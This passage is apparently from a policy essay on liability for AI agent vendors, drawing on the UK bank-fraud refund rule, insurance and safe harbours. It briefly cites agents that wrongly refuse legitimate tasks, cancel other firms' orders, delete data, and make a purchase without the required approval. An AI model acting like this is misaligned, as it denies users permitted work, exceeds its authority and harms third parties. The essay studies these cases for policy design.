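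Lichtman and Posner think this objection is misstated, because sellers in any competitive market keep little of the benefit their customers get. In the example, users would pay up to $2 more per run for an agent without the checker. That is more than the $1.50 per run the vendor would lose by removing it, so some vendor should offer one. Lichtman and Posner are concerned instead that people other than the subscriber benefit when the subscriber goes online. They would address this with a subsidy and keep the liability, just as nobody suspends health inspections because a popular restaurant brings customers to the shops next door.

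Their answer is persuasive if users can compare agents before choosing one. A user will notice when an agent refuses to pay her rent, but she can hardly know in advance how often it will refuse. Unless vendors publish how often their agents wrongly block tasks, the market will be slow to correct excessive caution, and legislators won't know how common it is.

Making the vendor liable could also make others careless. Lichtman and Posner reply that pedestrians can protect themselves by wearing bright clothes or staying at home, yet drivers still have to pay for running them over. Courts reduce a careless pedestrian's compensation instead of excusing the driver. Suppose a court likewise cut the supplier's award by 40% because it left a flaw in its portal. The vendor would pay $2.40 a run without monitoring and $1.60 with it. The vendor has a reason to monitor as long as it bears more than a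 third of the loss, so a court could also give the supplier a reason to fix its portal.

### When British banks had to pay

The United Kingdom has tried something similar with banks. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example as a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist. The bank carries out an instruction its customer really gave, as a vendor's agent usually does. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund scheme. Its members returned 68% of their customers' losses that year, while firms outside it returned 17%.

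The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds to fraud victims compulsory for most domestic bank transfers from 7 October 2024. The victim's bank or payment firm must normally refund the money within five business days, and the firm that received it covers half. No one has to show that either firm was careless. A firm may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected the outcome. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

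Firms must refund at most £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to the consumer organisation Which? in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full, so it weakens incentives much less than the model's $10,000 cap, which is a quarter of the typical loss.

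The equal split mattered more because receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, although they held the criminals' accounts and could have closed them. Half of the loss is also above the one-third share at which monitoring becomes worth its cost in the model.

The official evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), found that in the first year the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% over the first 18 months, because it leaves out losses that the rule doesn't cover.

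The evaluation suggests that the scheme is more than the "expensive refund mechanism" that industry critics call it (Payment Expert, 2026). Firms paid out about as much in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total of losses. Their extra spending, an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, went mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. This fits the model, which predicts that a company will do more to prevent harm once it has to pay for harm it could have stopped.

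It is harder to show that the rule caused the improvement, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm outside the old voluntary scheme told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls. But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to have more typical figures the next, regardless of the law, and the firms with the weakest controls had the most room to improve. The data also miss many investment scams, which victims can take more than a year to report.

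Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments sent abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. Losses from these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics first estimated the policy's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused all of the increase abroad, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, that estimate changes to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible, but they couldn't measure that growth.

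The evaluation has no figure for wrongly blocked payments because, according to Frontier Economics, firms did not supply comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and another worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff on time. But the financial ombudsman received few complaints about delays, and the number of transfers grew by 12% in the rule's first year. The British experience therefore supports the claim that liability makes intermediaries monitor, but it can't show whether they now monitor too much. Anyone writing a similar rule for agents should require vendors to count mistaken refusals from the first day.

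There was little sign that customers became careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, though some firms complained that the standard was hard to apply. This is weak evidence, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, and the rest could not have become careless because of it.

The comparison with agents is limited because the victims of these scams are the banks' own customers, and their bank statements show how much they lost. The supplier, by contrast, has no relationship with the vendor and would have to prove how much it lost from 300 cancellations. The British rule also left out online platforms, which could have helped. About 69% of the scams, by number, began on them, but they pay nothing towards the refunds. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of the year on which platforms the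 criminals use. A rule that made only the vendor pay for a loss like the one at PocketOS would have the same gap, since the cloud provider that stored the backups in the wrong place would have no new reason to move them.

### Moving the agent out of sight

Vendors could respond to liability by having their agents send requests from users' own devices, much as fraudsters moved to payments that the British rule didn't cover. The August 2026 ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* favoured an agent that worked this way. Miller (2026) wrote in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that the ruling could give developers "a powerful incentive" to build such agents.

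Suppose courts extended that approach beyond hacking law and stopped holding vendors liable for what local agents do. A strictly liable vendor pays $2 a run for a monitored cloud agent. It would save the whole $2 by moving the agent to the user's laptop and dropping the monitoring, but the supplier's expected loss would rise from $1 to $4.

A vendor may still be able to monitor a local agent. Perplexity's servers determine Comet's clicks, so Perplexity could check them about as easily as the vendor of a cloud agent could. Monitoring is harder when the model itself runs on the user's device, or when the vendor encrypts the agent's computer and gives only the user the key. If the remaining checks cost $1 and prevented only a fifth of the harms, worth 80 cents, even a strictly liable vendor would drop them.

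Lichtman and Posner would be suspicious of such a vendor. They argue that a company shouldn't escape liability because it chose, through its contracts, technology or corporate structure, to be unable to detect or deter harm. One of their examples is a taxi business that makes each cab a separate company, so that a crash victim can recover only from the company that owns that cab. If the law accepts such arrangements, companies will adopt them just to avoid liability.

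But a vendor may have legitimate reasons not to monitor its agents. An agent's logs can contain private messages, bank balances and the medical details of people who never dealt with the vendor. If the vendor stores these logs, hackers could steal them and opponents in a lawsuit could demand them. The judge in *Ambriz* also thought a company might count as an eavesdropper merely because it was able to use what it heard. A law that pushed every vendor to read all its agents' logs would be open to the objection that Lichtman and Posner themselves raised about telephone companies.

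A checker can run where the data is, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. A program on the user's laptop, or inside an encrypted version of Muse, could detect that an agent was about to cancel 300 orders belonging to other companies and stop it without reporting anything to the vendor. A court could then consider whether the vendor had supplied a decent checker, rather than what its staff had seen. However, the vendor would learn less from the agent's mistakes and would find it harder to prove that the checker had worked.

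### Disclaimers and indemnities

Vendors can also reduce their liability by contract. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer paid over the past year, which is $240 for a user who pays $20 a month. If the agent loses that user $40,000 once in 10,000 runs, the clause reduces the vendor's expected payment from $4 a run to 2.4 cents. If a court enforces the clause, the vendor has little reason beyond its reputation to prevent such losses.

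The supplier never agreed to any such limit and can still collect its $40,000 from the vendor. Under an indemnity, the user promises to repay the vendor for whatever outsiders recover from it, so the firm would then owe the vendor that $40,000.

The vendor's incentive to monitor depends on whether the firm can pay. If the firm can cover the full $40,000 loss, the vendor ends up bearing none of it and has no more reason to monitor than a conduit does. If the firm has only $10,000, the vendor must cover the remaining $30,000. The vendor then expects to pay $3 per run without monitoring and $1.75 with it, so it monitors.

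An indemnity therefore weakens the vendor's incentive most when the customer is a large company. These customers are also best able to refuse the clause, or to insist on monitoring and inspect it as a condition of accepting. Clauses that pass losses to consumers are harder to defend. A consumer can't negotiate them, may not have read them, and usually has too little money to reimburse the vendor for the supplier's loss, so such a clause could ruin the consumer without saving the vendor much.

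### Whether insurers could do the monitoring

Insurance preserves a vendor's incentive to monitor its agents if the insurer can verify the monitoring and set premiums accordingly. Before adding its own costs, the insurer would charge about $1 a run to cover a vendor that monitors and $4 to cover one that doesn't. The vendor would spend $1 on monitoring to save $3 in premiums, as it would if it were paying the claims itself. If the insurer can't verify the monitoring, it has to charge both vendors the same, and a fully insured vendor saves money by switching the monitoring off.

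Insurers often respond to this problem by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In the model, that part would have to be more than $13,333 of the $40,000, the same threshold as for a cap.

Insurers can check the precautions taken with AI agents more easily than those taken in many human activities. Shavell observed that insurers can check a physical safety device more easily than behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its staff. A monitoring program leaves records, and an insurer could make cover conditional on seeing them.

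Companies with too few assets to cover their potential liabilities most need insurance but have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a company with $30,000 considers buying full cover for a $100,000 liability. Seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so the company may reasonably decide not to insure. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that this tends to improve care only if insurers can observe how careful companies are, and that it may exclude companies that have few assets but do worthwhile work.

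Agents can also fail together, which makes their losses harder to insure. A faulty update to a popular model could make thousands of agents cancel the wrong orders on the same afternoon. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. Lichtman and Posner noted in 2004 that insurers refused to offer much cover against computer viruses because those losses are not independent.

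### Small vendors

In practice, much of the cost of monitoring is in building the system, so vendors with more runs pay less per run. The model leaves this out by assuming the same cost per run for every vendor. Suppose a checker costs $1 million a year to develop and maintain and almost nothing to run. A vendor with 10 million runs a year pays 10 cents a run. A vendor with 100,000 runs pays $10 a run, far more than the $3 of harm that the checker would prevent.

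The small vendor is then right not to build a monitoring system, but under strict liability it still has to charge users $4 a run for the harm, while its large competitor charges $1.10 for harm and monitoring together. The small vendor's price is higher because its agents are more dangerous to third parties, though some people would call the gap unfair to start-ups. Exempting small companies from strict liability would send more tasks to the agents with the weakest checks.

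A better remedy is to let small vendors buy monitoring from outside providers. In the British evaluation, 12 of 23 payment firms said they had used such providers to deal with fraud since 2023, and several people in the industry thought the refund rule had increased demand for these services. The burden was still uneven. Most firms in the sample saw refund costs fall or rise by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one saw them rise by 2.6% of revenue.

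It is hard to tell how much such costs discourage new companies. Britain's share of worldwide investment in financial technology fell from about 12% before 2023 to 7–8% since 2024, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that the refund rule caused the drop. Lerner's study of *Cablevision* pointed to a large effect of liability on investment, but its data were limited.

### Safe harbours with conditions

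Legislators have options between full liability and none. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) suggests combining three approaches to harm by AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is immunity for companies that accept obligations such as outside audits and public disclosures. The net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

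A safe harbour for agents might require the vendor to keep logs, ask the user to confirm important steps, and provide a control that stops the agent immediately. A vendor would know in advance what it had to do, whereas under negligence it finds out from a court years later. The conditions are also fairly easy to check, but each is less effective than it seems.

Logs help a court or an insurer reconstruct what happened, but they don't prevent anything by themselves. A stop control is useful only if someone has time to use it. It could have saved most of the supplier's orders once the supplier complained, but the deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, which was probably too fast for anyone to stop.

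Confirmation steps can fail too. In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his approval, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. Haykel uses the episode to show that agents can cause harm even when their design isn't grossly careless. Legislators would have to decide whether a vendor keeps its immunity when the required step exists but doesn't work. If so, a vendor could meet the condition without making sure the step works, but otherwise it would lose immunity in many of the cases where it would want it.

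A vendor could also meet all three conditions without checking what its agents do. Suppose that meeting them costs 20 cents a run and prevents 30% of the harm. A vendor in the safe harbour would spend the 20 cents and do nothing more. The total cost to society would be $3 a run (20 cents plus $2.80 in remaining harm), compared with $2 if the vendor had monitored. The safe harbour would be worse than ordinary negligence, under which the same vendor would have monitored to avoid paying $4. Any list of conditions should therefore include automatic checks on actions that are hard to reverse, and require some evidence that the checks work.

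Even a good list goes out of date. Suppose a new precaution costs 30 cents a run and halves the $1 of harm that monitoring misses. A strictly liable vendor would adopt it because it costs less than the 50 cents of harm it prevents, but a vendor with immunity has no reason to until the legislature amends the list. That could take years, while the products change every few months.

A legislature could reduce this problem by giving vendors that met the conditions a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. The supplier could overcome the presumption by pointing to a cheap precaution that the vendor had ignored, and could use the logs required by the statute as evidence. Vendors would lose some certainty, but they would have a reason to keep looking for better precautions.

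Under either the safe harbour or the presumption, a supplier harmed by a careful vendor's agent would bear the full $40,000 loss. A fund could pay such claims from a charge of about $1 on each monitored run, which would also make users pay the real cost of the tasks they request. If every vendor paid the same charge, though, careful vendors would subsidise the rest, so the fund would have to base each vendor's charge on its record, as an insurer does.

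The British rule suggests another combination, in which a vendor is strictly liable up to a cap high enough to cover most losses, and liable above it only for negligence. With a cap of $100,000, the supplier would recover its $40,000 without proving that anyone was careless, and the vendor would still have a strong reason to monitor. A start-up that took reasonable care would know its maximum liability per incident and could insure against it. The cap would need to apply to each victim separately. Otherwise, a thousand suppliers hurt by one faulty update would get only $100 each.
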